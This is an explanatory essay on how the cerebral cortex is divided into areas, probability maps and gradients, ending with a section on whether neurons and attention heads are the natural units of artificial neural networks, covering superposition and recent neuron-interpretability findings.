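Several divisions of the cortex may be correct, but Hayden (2022), in *The pernicious danger of cortical brain maps*, argues that areas should not be the main one, because they are both too large and too small. They are too large because important differences lie inside them. Hayden's laboratory used connections to divide the central orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, into subregions whose borders do not follow those based on cell structure. The subregions differed in function at least as much as neighbouring areas do. Areas are too small because some functions change gradually over many of them, and others belong to networks whose parts are far apart.

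Hayden also thinks that maps influence research in a way that makes them look more accurate than they are. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, is well known for detecting conflict between possible responses. Researchers who study conflict therefore look there, while others avoid it because reviewers might attribute their results to conflict. After some years, the literature links the area to conflict far more closely than its function justifies. Similarly, early theories of choice assigned evaluation, comparison and selection to separate regions, but most prefrontal regions turned out to take part in all three. Hayden thinks researchers then put too much effort into subtle differences between the regions and too little into how the brain makes a choice.

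In 2026 Hayden, Sarah Heilbronner and Seng Bum Michael Yoo extended the argument in *Nature Neuroscience*. According to a summary by Arbizu Gómez, a doctoral researcher writing for a rehabilitation company, the three neuroscientists argue that maps based on cells, connections, receptors and gene activity draw different borders between areas, and that large recordings find signals about decisions, memory and value in many areas at once. They accept that areas differ in anatomy but deny that areas are the central principle of how the brain works, and they warn against assuming that each area must have one special function of its own. They recommend asking how the brain carries out a function before asking where, and considering networks, gradients and the joint activity of many neurons as possible answers.

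Hayden offers research on attention as an example to follow, because researchers in that field studied how attention changes the activity of neurons and spent little time looking for an attention area. But Hayden also credits the older approach, looking for the areas responsible for particular functions, with identifying the motor regions that made brain-controlled prostheses possible.

Van Essen and Glasser defend areas as one of several levels of organisation, and they do not claim that areas are uniform. They count an area as a unit because its local wiring and long-distance connections together allow it to perform a particular set of computations. A macaque's V1 contains about 1,000 modules, each about 1 mm across, which analyse different small parts of the visual field. V2 has stripes that repeat about every 4 mm. An area may also belong to several overlapping networks. On this view,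 differences inside areas and functions spread over many of them are to be expected.

Petersen and colleagues also defended areas in 2024, drawing mainly on animal studies. They objected to interpretations of brain scans that would require areas to move over short periods, or that treat large gradients as the basic form of organisation. Like Hayden, they rejected the idea that an area corresponds exactly to one psychological function. Steven Petersen later co-authored the preprint on chains, so one can accept areas and still conclude that they don't capture how the association cortex is organised.

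The defence has a weakness in the criteria themselves. Each of the four has exceptions, even in the visual and touch areas where researchers know most. Van Essen and Glasser report most of these openly:

- Cell structure: most of V2's outer border is subtle in ordinary cell stains. In the mouse's main touch area, by contrast, stains show seven distinct subareas for different parts of the body, and anatomists still count it as one area.
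- Function: neurons in V2 share many of the preferences of neurons in V1, so the difference is partly one of degree.
- Connections: in macaques, auditory cortex sends fibres to the part of V1 that handles the edge of the visual field but not to the part for the centre. V2 is divided too, with its edge part more strongly connected to the parietal lobe and its central part to the temporal lobe.
- An orderly map: several of the mouse's higher visual areas represent only part of the visual field.

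A difference in structure or connections therefore counts as a border in some places and as variation within an area in others. This matters a great deal in the frontal cortex, where the four criteria rarely coincide and the chains are most common, but it hardly matters for V1, because all four criteria coincide at its edge.

Areas remain a good way to organise the early sensory cortex, and Hayden's criticism does little to change that. The case for making them central to the study of decisions or memory is much weaker. The maps differ most in the regions involved in those functions, and Le Merre and colleagues found in mice that groups of neurons with similar activity don't match the anatomical borders there. One could test directly whether areas matter by measuring how much knowing a neuron's area improves predictions of its activity when its connections and its position along a gradient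 are already known. If the predictions don't improve, the area contributes little to an explanation, although it may still be a useful name for a location.

### Is "incommensurable" the right word?

Philosophers call schemes that can't be reconciled "incommensurable." The term comes from mathematics, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn applied it to rival scientific theories that lack a common measure. Their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, and they use the same words in different senses. For example, "planet" included the Sun and excluded the Earth until Copernicus's theory reversed this.

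Kuhn's later work concentrated on classification. He held that two kinds in the same vocabulary can't overlap unless one contains the other, as "animal" contains "dog". If a rival vocabulary has kinds that partly overlap with these, we can't simply add them to the first vocabulary, although a person can learn both. Cross-cutting brain maps look like this at first sight, because a chain and a cell-based area overlap and neither contains the other.

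Unlike Kuhn's examples, however, brain maps share a set of coordinates, so anyone can lay two maps over each other and calculate what percentage of one region lies in another. Researchers can therefore agree on which piece of tissue they mean even when they disagree about every border.

Researchers can translate results from one map to another unless they keep the regions and discard the coordinates. Suppose the odd patches in the twelve-patch strip have an activity of 1 and the even patches 0. A researcher who uses map A and publishes only the average for each half will report 0.5 and 0.5. Nobody can recover map B's result from those two numbers, because many other patterns would give the same averages. If the researcher publishes the value for each patch, anyone can calculate the averages for either map.

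Ranking the maps is harder. Arslan and colleagues compared methods and found that none was best on every measure, and there is no neutral way to decide whether reproducibility matters more than agreement with myelin. But researchers can rank maps for a single stated purpose, and supporters of different maps usually accept each other's measurements.

Kuhn's point about words does apply to "function". Constable notes that in the four criteria for an area, it means what a cell does, not what a group of neurons does together. So one person can say that areas differ in function, and another that function doesn't follow the borders of areas, without contradicting each other. But defining the word clears this up, and evidence has changed minds across the two camps. Gordon and colleagues expected chains and cell-based areas to match, measured both in the same coordinates, and concluded that they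 don't. "Cross-cutting" therefore describes their result better than "incommensurable", which would imply that they had no common standard for comparing the two.

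## What has neuroscience done without one agreed map?

Two accurate maps of the cortex can have borders that cross each other, but researchers still have to decide which regions to measure and how to report where they found something. They have responded in five main ways: accepting only borders that several measurements share, publishing probabilities instead of fixed borders, replacing borders with gradients, keeping many atlases while measuring how they correspond, and judging each unit by the purpose it serves.

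### Requiring several measurements to agree

In *A Multi-modal Parcellation of Human Cerebral Cortex*, Glasser, Coalson and colleagues (2016) produced the best-known map of this kind, with 180 areas in each hemisphere. They made it from scans of 210 healthy adults aged 22 to 35 in the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging study, and tested it on another 210, none related to anyone in the first group.

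Their data covered all four criteria for an area. For structure, they measured cortical thickness and estimated myelin by comparing two types of MRI scan. They used activity during seven tasks for function and functional connectivity at rest for connections. For the fourth criterion, internal maps, they worked out the maps of the visual areas from resting activity.

After aligning the brains and averaging each measurement over the 210 people, they calculated how steeply it changed at every point on the cortex. Places where a measurement changes steeply form ridges, and each ridge is a possible border. Nearly all the borders they accepted met four conditions:

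- Ridges from at least two independent measurements overlapped.
- Similar ridges appeared in roughly the same place in the other hemisphere.
- The ridges did not come from a known fault in the images.
- The cortex on the two sides differed by a large and statistically significant amount.

Area 55b, a small area in the frontal lobe, is their main example. It has less myelin than the areas above, below and behind it, becomes active when people listen to stories, and is connected differently from its neighbours. Adolf Hopf of the Vogt school had already drawn a lightly myelinated area there. Of the 180 areas, 83 matched ones that earlier researchers had described, and 97 were new.

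People still made many of the decisions. Two neuroanatomists, Glasser and David Van Essen, drew the first version of every border, decided which ridges were faults in the images, and chose the measurements that mattered for each. A program then adjusted each border's exact path. The two neuroanatomists also decided what counted as an area. The cortex for touch and movement contained five parts for different regions of the body, which showed up clearly both at rest and during tasks, but they called these "subareas" and left them out of the total. In other places they merged areas that microscopes can separate but their scans could not. They regard their total of 180 as a likely lower bound.

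To find the areas in new people, they trained a program to recognise each one by its combination of values on 112 maps of the cortex. The program compared each area with the cortex within 30 mm of it. In the second group of 210 people, it detected 96.6% of the areas. The criterion was lenient, because an area counted as detected if its size was between one third and three times its size on the group map. The program could get credit for an area in slightly the wrong place.

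Unusual brains provide better evidence, because a program that had only learned the average map could not have found their layouts. In 89% of the first group, area 55b lay between two areas involved in eye movements. In 4% it was further up, and in 6% the two eye areas met and split it in two. The program found these unusual layouts in the cases that the researchers checked by eye, and the layouts reappeared in repeat scans of the same people.

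In the second group, 96% of the borders also separated areas that differed by more than one standard deviation in at least two kinds of data. This is strong evidence that most of the borders mark real differences. It doesn't show that 180 is the right number of areas, because a program could probably also learn to recognise the two halves of a single area if they differed consistently.

The agreement between measurements is also somewhat less impressive than it looks. Glasser and colleagues did not remove the brain's average signal, a common processing step, partly because removing it moved the connectivity borders away from those found with other measurements. They had a plausible reason, but their choice selected for some of the agreement. When they retrained the program without task data, it still detected 96.4% of the areas, and they suggest that the task data mostly repeated information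 already in the resting data. Measurements that carry much the same information tend to agree even where both are misleading.

The method's main drawback is that it can miss real borders. If two properties of the cortex divide it along different lines, a rule that requires agreement drops any border that appears in only one of them.

### Publishing probabilities

Even if everyone agreed on the list of areas, the areas would lie in different places in different people. A probability map records, for each point on a standard brain, the share of people in whom that point belongs to a given area.

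Julich-Brain gives the probability that a point lies in each area, based on cell structure, and Glasser and colleagues did the same with their program's maps of living people. A researcher who finds activity at a given point in the brain might then report that it lies in area *A* in 45% of people and in area *B* in 40%, which is more honest than naming area *A* alone. Such maps can be very reproducible. When Glasser and colleagues assigned every point to its most probable area, the maps from their two groups had a Dice overlap of 0.96, whereas two maps of the same person from different scans had a median overlap of 0.72.

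The averaging that makes the group map reproducible also hides how individual brains are arranged. When someone's area 55b is in two pieces, the gap slightly lowers the average probability in the middle of the area, but nobody could tell from the average that anyone has two pieces. A probability of 50% may mean that half of all people have the area somewhere else, or that the program aligned their brains badly. A surgeon needs the patient's own layout, which requires individual mapping like that done by Gordon and colleagues.

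Probability maps also depend on an assumed list of areas. Two atlases with different borders can each assign a point to one of their own areas with 90% probability, and neither probability measures uncertainty about whether the area should be on the list.

Another way to soften borders is to let one point belong to several units, with a weight of, say, 0.6 in one network and 0.4 in another. Bijsterbosch, Harrison and colleagues discuss this approach in *Challenges and future directions for representations of functional brain organization* (2020). The weights describe mixed membership within a single brain rather than probabilities. Bijsterbosch and colleagues think that areas with definite borders may be the best large-scale model of the brain itself. Overlapping units may still be a better model of fMRI data, because the scanner blurs together signals from many groups of neurons. Several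 comparisons have also found that overlapping units predict behaviour better, but this doesn't show that the brain has no borders.

### Replacing borders with gradients

If the cortex changes gradually, one can describe each point by its position along a scale instead of assigning it to an area. *Situating the default-mode network along a principal gradient of macroscale cortical organization* (Margulies, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) did this for the whole cortex. Like many parcellations, its method starts from a table of connection profiles with one row for each point.

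1. Keep the strongest 10% of the values in each row and set the rest to zero.
2. Calculate the similarity *W*ᵢⱼ of every pair of rows, using the cosine of the angle between them.
3. Place the points along a line so that points with similar profiles lie close together.

The tutorial by Bajada and colleagues explains the last step as choosing positions *x*ᵢ that make

Σᵢⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)²

as small as possible. Johansen-Berg and colleagues minimised the same kind of sum when they rearranged their table for the SMA, except that their positions had to be whole numbers. Here the positions can take any value, so putting every point in the same place would reduce the sum to zero. To prevent this, one requires that Σ *d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ² = 1 and Σ *d*ᵢ*x*ᵢ = 0, where *d*ᵢ is the total similarity of point *i* to the other points. The solutions then satisfy

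**Lx** = *λ***Dx**,

where **D** has the values *d*ᵢ on its diagonal and **L** = **D** − **W**. The smallest *λ* is zero and belongs to the useless solution with every point in one place. The next smallest gives the main gradient, the one after that gives the second gradient, and so on. Margulies and colleagues used a close relative of this method called diffusion map embedding. As *Hierarchical fluctuation shapes a dynamic flow linked to states of consciousness* describes it, the positions come from a random walk between points, in which steps between similar points are more likely.

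In the invented table of six points from the discussion of connection maps, clustering left open whether points 1 to 4 formed one parcel or two. The main gradient puts points 1 to 4 in one place and points 5 and 6 in another. The second gradient separates points 1 and 2 from points 3 and 4. The gradients show both distinctions in order of importance, so nobody has to choose between two parcels and three.

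In the cortex, the main gradient runs from the primary sensory and motor areas at one end to the default mode network at the other. This network is a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together at rest and drops when people do a demanding task. The order of regions along the gradient also follows distance along the cortical surface, and the default mode network lies far from the sensory and motor areas.

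A single gradient leaves out much of the variance in resting brain scans. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* reports that the first five gradients together account for about 55% of the variance in one large set of these scans. The second gradient separates vision from touch and movement, and the third separates the default mode network from a network for cognitive control.

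Gradients don't remove the disagreement between structure and function either. *Microstructural and functional gradients are increasingly dissociated in transmodal cortices* compared the main functional gradient with gradients based on the tissue's fine structure. The correlation was 0.52 with structural data from MRI and 0.31 with data from stained slices, so the functional gradient shares about a quarter of its variation with the first and a tenth with the second.

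The word "gradient" can also mislead, because the method orders points by similarity whether or not they change smoothly. In the six-point example, the main gradient is a sudden step, and Bajada and colleagues also got steps when they tested the method on artificial data with six uniform parcels.

### How a gradient can be an artefact

The opposite mistake is to find a smooth gradient in data that contain none. Researchers often smooth fMRI data by replacing the signal at each point with an average over its surroundings. Suppose a row of points contains only independent random noise, and a program replaces each value with the average of that point and its two neighbours. Adjacent averages now share two of their three values, so they correlate at 2/3. Averages two steps apart correlate at 1/3, and more distant ones don't correlate. Nearby points also end up with similar connection profiles.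 The best arrangement of the points on a line by similarity is then their original order, which looks like a smooth gradient from one end to the other.

Watson and Andrews (2023), in *Connectopic mapping techniques do not reflect functional gradients in the brain*, tested on a realistic scale whether processing alone can produce gradients. They took scans of 15 people watching *Forrest Gump*, made a second dataset with random noise in place of the brain signals, and processed both in the usual ways. In many regions, smoothing alone produced gradients from the noise, and so did interpolation alone, the step that transfers the data onto a standard brain. These gradients looked very similar to the ones from the real scans, although statistical tests found differences in some cases. Gradients across the whole cortex were less vulnerable, but whether the published ones reappeared depended heavily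 on how the data were processed.

Some gradients within regions may still be real. Watson and Andrews had shown, in *An evaluation of how connectopic mapping reveals visual field maps in V1*, that the method can recover the known map of the visual field in V1. But most of the cortex has no independent map to check the results against. *Two long-axis dimensions of hippocampal-cortical integration support memory function* answered the criticism for the hippocampus by repeating its analysis with different amounts of smoothing and with random data. Its gradients stayed stable, and the random data gave no meaningful ones. Since this study and the one it answered got different results from noise, the risk of finding false gradients seems to depend on the region and the processing, so each new study should run similar checks.

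The threshold also matters when mapping the whole cortex. Bajada and colleagues found a somewhat different main gradient from Margulies and colleagues. They think the most important reason is that they kept all positive correlations, while Margulies and colleagues kept only the top 10%. A strict threshold discards moderate connections, while a loose one keeps more chance correlations. The shape of the main gradient depends partly on this setting, just as the number of parcels depends partly on a setting in clustering.

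The Vogt–Bailey index is a compromise between areas and gradients. It divides the second smallest *λ* by the average of all the *λ*s except the smallest. The index is near 1 for a uniform patch and 0 for one that splits into two unconnected parts. It is 0.32 for the six points in the example and 0.91 for points 1 to 4 alone. Calculating it for a small neighbourhood around every point on the cortex shows where change is sudden and where it is gradual. Smoothing raises the index, so researchers can compare values between places in the same scan, but a high value alone doesn't prove that there is no border.

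### Keeping many atlases and comparing them

Many neuroscientists accept that there will be several atlases and try to make results comparable across them. Bijsterbosch and colleagues explain why this is harder than matching regions. For example, if patients with some illness have weaker functional connectivity between the frontal and parietal lobes than healthy people, researchers could find this difference in at least four forms.

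| What the researchers measure | What they find in patients | How they would probably explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of each point in a few large networks | Lower weights in the frontoparietal network | The network has a different layout |
| Correlations between many small regions | A weaker correlation between frontal and parietal regions | The regions communicate less |
| Positions along a gradient | Frontal and parietal regions lie further apart | The order of processing has changed |
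| The strength of the signal in each region | A weaker signal | The regions are less active |

Any of the four explanations might work equally well for a diagnostic test, but they conflict as theories of the illness and could suggest different treatments. Some may be wrong, or several may be valid descriptions of the same change, and researchers often can't tell which is the case from fMRI alone.

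Bijsterbosch and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rules rather than a single standard map. Researchers should justify their choice of units, state the assumptions behind it, repeat the analysis with other units where possible, and share their code and results. If removing the brain's average signal changes a finding, they should publish both versions of the analysis. Bijsterbosch and colleagues do, however, consider atlases based only on the brain's folds unsuitable for studies of resting activity.

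Names are a separate problem. "Network" can mean the whole brain, a group of regions, or a single unit with several scattered parts. In 2019 Lucina Uddin, Thomas Yeo and Nathan Spreng proposed naming six large networks by their anatomy, so the default mode network would be called the medial frontoparietal network. With anatomical names, people can agree on which network they mean even if they disagree about what it does.

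Uddin, Yeo, Spreng and others later released the Network Correspondence Toolbox, a program that compares a new result with many published atlases. It calculates the result's Dice overlap with each atlas network and tests whether that overlap is greater than it would be for randomly rotated maps. This is a big improvement on choosing a network name by eye, but Dice, like the adjusted Rand index, can't distinguish one region lying inside another from two regions that partly overlap. A region of 100 points that lies entirely inside a network of 400 has a Dice score of 0.4, and so do two networks of 250 points that share 100.

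If a finding holds when researchers switch atlases, it probably doesn't depend on one atlas's borders. It could still be wrong if all the atlases come from similar scans with similar blurring. If the finding appears with only some atlases, researchers know there is a problem but can't tell from the comparison which atlas to trust.

### Judging a unit by its purpose

Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, argue that we can't judge whether a unit has succeeded without saying what it is for. (Margulies also led the 2016 study of gradients.) They compare scientific concepts to tools and judge a concept by how well it helps researchers describe, classify, explain or predict something about the brain.

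They use the cortical column as an example of failure. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle recorded from neurons in the touch cortex of cats. Neurons directly above and below each other responded alike, but the responses changed abruptly about every half millimetre along the surface. Mountcastle and many others came to hope that such columns were the building blocks of the whole cortex, each with a definite border and each performing the same computation. Both supporters and critics accept that finding this building block was the main goal of the concept. After seventy years of research, three problems remain:

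- Columns have no visible borders. Stained slices show vertical bands of cells but nothing that separates one column from the next. Mountcastle later proposed much narrower "minicolumns", held together by strong vertical connections, but about 90% of the synapses in question turned out to link to neurons more than 0.1 mm away.
- Many areas are not organised in columns. In the primary auditory cortex, for example, some of the orderly maps exist only in certain layers.
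- Columns vary between and within species. Rats have neurons that respond to edges at particular angles, as cats do, but don't group them into columns. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined lacked the columns in V1 that favour one eye or the other.

Haueis and Margulies would retire a concept if it keeps failing at its central goal even after methods improve. They would replace it only if the goal is still worth pursuing and the new concept avoids the old one's problems. One candidate to replace the column is the "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of neuron. It avoids the first two problems because it requires neither a border nor similar responses. Whether it holds for all mammals is still unknown. Other researchers think there is no common building block and would drop the column without replacing it. Researchers can retire the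 concept and still accept that columns exist. Columns remain useful for testing new scanning methods and for studying how the cortex evolved.

The default mode network is a more complicated case. Haueis and Margulies think a new concept should be anchored in a property that matters for the research goal, and that other scientists should be able to apply it in new situations. "Default mode" originally referred to a balance between blood flow and oxygen use, but that balance is nearly the same throughout the resting brain, so it can't explain what distinguishes this network from the rest of the brain. Researchers could reliably find the network by its correlated activity, so the concept worked for describing how the brain's signals are organised, but it did not identify what the network contributes to thought.

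The concept did very well on the other condition. Researchers have used it to study mind-wandering, memories of one's own life, Alzheimer's disease and depression. Haueis and Margulies think the vague name helped, because it let people pursue competing ideas about the network's function without settling on one too early. They now suggest a property that could anchor the concept: the network may process the information least directly tied to the senses, since it lies at the far end of the main gradient. The idea is testable, but it relies on a gradient that changes with the threshold.

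### Does this make "correct" too easy?

One objection is that almost any division serves some purpose, so every map could count as correct. *Geometric influences on the regional organization of the mammalian brain* (Pang, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) provides a good test case, a method that divides the cortex using only its shape. The method finds the longest wave pattern that fits on the surface, cuts the cortex where the wave crosses zero, and repeats this on each piece. The result looks roughly like an even grid. Yet in one set of scans, its regions had more uniform functional connectivity than those of 15 of the 17 established maps in the comparison. In two other sets, they were more uniform than those of 16 of the 17.

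Pang and colleagues suggest that this works because the shape of the developing brain affects how chemical signals spread, and these signals help form the brain's areas. If the only purpose were to have uniform regions, the grid would be "more correct" than nearly every map based on cells, activity or connections, but few neuroscientists would move the border of V1 to fit it.

Haueis and Margulies don't discuss this objection directly, but they could reply to it using their conditions. A concept has to help with a goal shared by the research community, so its supporters can't invent a purpose to suit whatever they find. It must also identify a property that researchers can measure, and they may find that the property is missing or doesn't help with the goal. The column and the default mode network both failed in this way despite being very popular. By these standards the grid succeeds as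 a way to compress data. Anyone who also claimed that its borders were those of cortical areas would have to show that the borders match changes in structure or function, and the claim could prove false.

Rival uses of a concept can't always coexist. For example, neuroscientists call the cortex a hierarchy in two senses. In one, an area ranks higher if it represents more complex information, which puts the visual area V4 in the middle of the visual system. In the other, an area ranks higher if it is more central to the network of connections, which by some measures puts V4 near the top of the whole brain. Researchers can keep both senses if they serve different goals, but will eventually have to choose if the two compete to explain the same thing.

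This is a good reply as long as researchers state the goal before they test the unit. Otherwise supporters can switch to an easier goal, as someone might defend the column by pointing to its use in testing scanners. The word "persistently" is also open to interpretation. Researchers have studied the default mode network under that name since 2003 without agreeing on what it does for thought, and Haueis and Margulies still count its ambiguity partly in its favour. They don't say how much longer the ambiguity could last before they would count it as a failure.

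## Are neurons and attention heads the natural parts of a neural network?

Artificial neurons and attention heads have exact borders, unlike most units of the cortex. To count as natural parts, they also have to match the steps of the network's computation. A division that doesn't match these steps can be useless even if it is exact. For example, cutting a computer program into blocks of 100 lines would leave many blocks starting or stopping in the middle of an operation.

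### Why a neuron's axis is special

The mathematics gives one reason to expect a match. Suppose a researcher rotates every vector in the residual stream by the same matrix **R**, and also rotates the weights *w* with which each component reads the stream. Since

(**R***w*) · (**R***x*) = *w* · *x*,

each component receives the same number as before and the network's output stays the same, apart from small complications with normalisation. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream has no privileged basis. Its individual numbers are only one of endlessly many equally good sets of coordinates.

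Neurons can't be rotated in this way without changing what the network computes, because the network applies the function *f* to each one separately. Suppose *f* turns negative numbers into zero, and two neurons have totals of 1 and −1. Their activations are then 1 and 0. If we rotate the pair (1, −1) by 45 degrees before applying *f*, we get (1.41, 0), which *f* leaves unchanged. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

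A property that lies along one neuron's axis can therefore have its own threshold, while a property spread over two neurons has to share their thresholds with other properties. This makes training more likely to line properties up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Hu and colleagues note that in image networks, how interpretable the units look depends on the choice of axes, so the neurons' axes seem to matter in practice too.

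Attention heads have a similar status. Each head converts its own scores into proportions, so blending two heads generally changes what the network computes, which makes the head a definite unit. The separate numbers inside a head are not definite units, because each score is the dot product of two vectors and rotating both together leaves it unchanged.

### From single cells to population codes

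The neuron doctrine had comparable support in biology, since each nerve cell is a separate body that sends its own signals. It explained less well what those signals represent. Hu and colleagues cite a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex in which Mattia Rigotti and colleagues could still decode a task's variables from the remaining population as a whole after excluding the individually selective cells.

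An invented example with two brain cells shows how this is possible. An animal does task A or task B and sees cue 1 or cue 2.

| | Cell P | Cell Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Task A, cue 1** | active | active |
| **Task A, cue 2** | silent | silent |
| **Task B, cue 1** | silent | active |
| **Task B, cue 2** | active | silent |

Each cell is active half the time in both tasks, so neither is selective for the task. But the two cells are active at the same times during task A and at opposite times during task B, so the task can be identified from their combined activity. When many cells carry information jointly like this, it is called a population code.

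Decoding shows that information is present, which is weaker than showing that the rest of the brain uses it. Hu and colleagues point out that scientists can decode a picture's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the picture. They also cite an image network in which manipulating single interpretable units changed the network's behaviour. Population codes therefore don't rule out the artificial neuron as a unit, but they do mean that a search through single neurons can miss information.

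### Mixed neurons and superposition

Interpretability researchers turned away from neurons mainly because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. In the most famous example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The problem looked worse in language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14.

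The leading explanation was superposition. Suppose a network has five features to represent and only two neurons. It can't give the features perpendicular directions, but it can spread them evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring directions then have a cosine of 0.31, and the others have a cosine of −0.81. If each feature is active alone at full strength, the neurons have these values (allowing negative ones):

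| Active feature | Direction | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 responds to every feature, so its value alone is ambiguous. A value of 0.31 could come from feature 2, feature 5, or feature 1 at about a third of its strength.

A later component can still recover feature 1 by using both neurons. It takes the dot product of their values with feature 1's direction, which gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. If it then subtracts 0.31 and sets negative results to zero, only feature 1 produces an output above zero.

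This fails when certain features are active together. Features 1 and 3, for example, add up to (0.19, 0.59). The product of this sum with either feature's own direction is only 0.19, so a component detects neither. Its product with feature 2's direction is 0.62, so a component that detects feature 2 will respond even though that feature is absent. Superposition causes far fewer of these errors when features are rarely active. If each feature is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about one input in 1,000. If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together on 81% of them.

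A mixed neuron is not proof of superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways in which neurons can respond to several things. In the simplest, there are as many neurons as features. Two features lie in perpendicular directions, each halfway between the two neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, at 0.71 of full strength, and the features don't interfere.

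### Attention heads with several jobs

GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons but only 144 heads, so if the network needs to move many kinds of information, some heads probably do more than one job. Two jobs can share a head more easily if they rarely arise in the same text. For example, a head could attend to the last person's name in a story and to the last open bracket in computer code. The two jobs can use different directions in the vectors from which the head calculates its attention scores.

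When a text contains both names and brackets, the head's two jobs interfere. If a name and a bracket get equal scores and everything else gets very low ones, the head takes half its information from each. Someone who studied the head only on stories would call it a name head and miss this interference.

Several heads can also share one function. Their outputs add up in the residual stream, so two heads that each contribute half of the information have the same effect as one that contributes all of it. Removing either one would then reveal only half the effect, or less if later components compensate. For both reasons, a head can have exact borders without being the right unit for explaining a behaviour.

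### Were the classic examples misread?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of the evidence against neurons as the natural parts of a network was mistaken. Cammarata had helped produce that evidence as a co-author of *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that introduced superposition with a circuit from InceptionV1. Cammarata now wrote that neurons in InceptionV1 don't combine arbitrary things, and that researchers can study them without first training a second network to untangle them.

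The new account of the cat-and-car neuron depends on a change of method. Researchers had used a program that alters an image step by step until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The training data contained many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add fur and whiskers even when they weren't needed to activate the neuron. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* reports that Cammarata constrained the program to activate the network much as real images do, and also looked for images that made the neuron strongly negative. The neuron turned out to respond to V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the fronts of cars, and to go negative for round shapes.

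*Zoom In* showed a car feature that appeared to feed into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, much as the later component recovers feature 1 in the five-feature example. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a strong objection to the original example, because superposition is only useful to a network if something can read the features back out. Leiphone explains that the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and have symmetrical sides, as many cars and dogs do.

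Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the improved version's last layer were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though in the smaller ones a single neuron responded to many kinds of car instead of one.

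The 99 to 100% figure shows that an image network can have readable neurons throughout. It is weaker evidence about the original network, whose deep layers are still messy when Cammarata retrains it unchanged. Anthropic had already shown that architecture matters by replacing the function *f* in a language model with SoLU, which raised the share of neurons that looked interpretable from 35% to 60%. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* warns that the change may have made other features harder to find, and treats the results as moderate evidence for superposition. An architecture can apparently make neurons look cleaner while leaving some features mixed together.

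In a more direct test, Cammarata cut one of InceptionV1's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, this one should have done so. Instead, Leiphone reports, all ten neurons were interpretable, but each covered a broader range of features. One responded to curves and rings that about ten separate detectors had previously covered. The result counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always produces arbitrary mixtures. The test could have been harder, though, because simple shapes are common and closely related, and superposition should be most useful for rare features.

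Gorton (2024) had reached a different view of the early layers by training sparse autoencoders on them, including on the layer that Cammarata later compressed. At least some neurons that nobody had been able to interpret helped to represent interpretable features. Both findings could be right, because a neuron can respond to something recognisable and still contribute to a pattern that is visible only across several neurons.

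### What counts as one job?

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron first detects one thing, and its later responses develop from earlier ones. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These responses would look unrelated to someone who examined the neuron only at the end of training.

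A short chain of associations can link almost any two things, so explanations of this kind are easy to invent. Leiphone retells an example in which a neuron's responses go from yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli by way of colour, round shapes and dogs in fields. Watching a neuron during training is a reasonable safeguard because it shows whether the responses appeared in that order. An explanation devised afterwards from the trained neuron alone would be much weaker evidence.

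The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor, related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and only 2 to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

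These percentages depend on several choices, and Cammarata is open about them:

- How weak an activation to include. Including weak ones usually adds related topics. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.
- Whether to rank activations by percentile or by their strength relative to the neuron's maximum.
- What to count as one thing, for example whether similar idioms in two languages are one topic or two.
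- Whether to look only at earlier text. The tool sometimes listed an unrelated job for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was in fact detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

Cammarata thinks the exact score matters little and included a number because early readers wanted one. Counting by pole also makes the result look cleaner than counting by neuron would, because a neuron with one function at each pole has two functions overall.

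A better test is whether a description predicts what a neuron will do on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran this test in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used it to judge whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when it had to tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text. That task is fairly easy, because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's topic.

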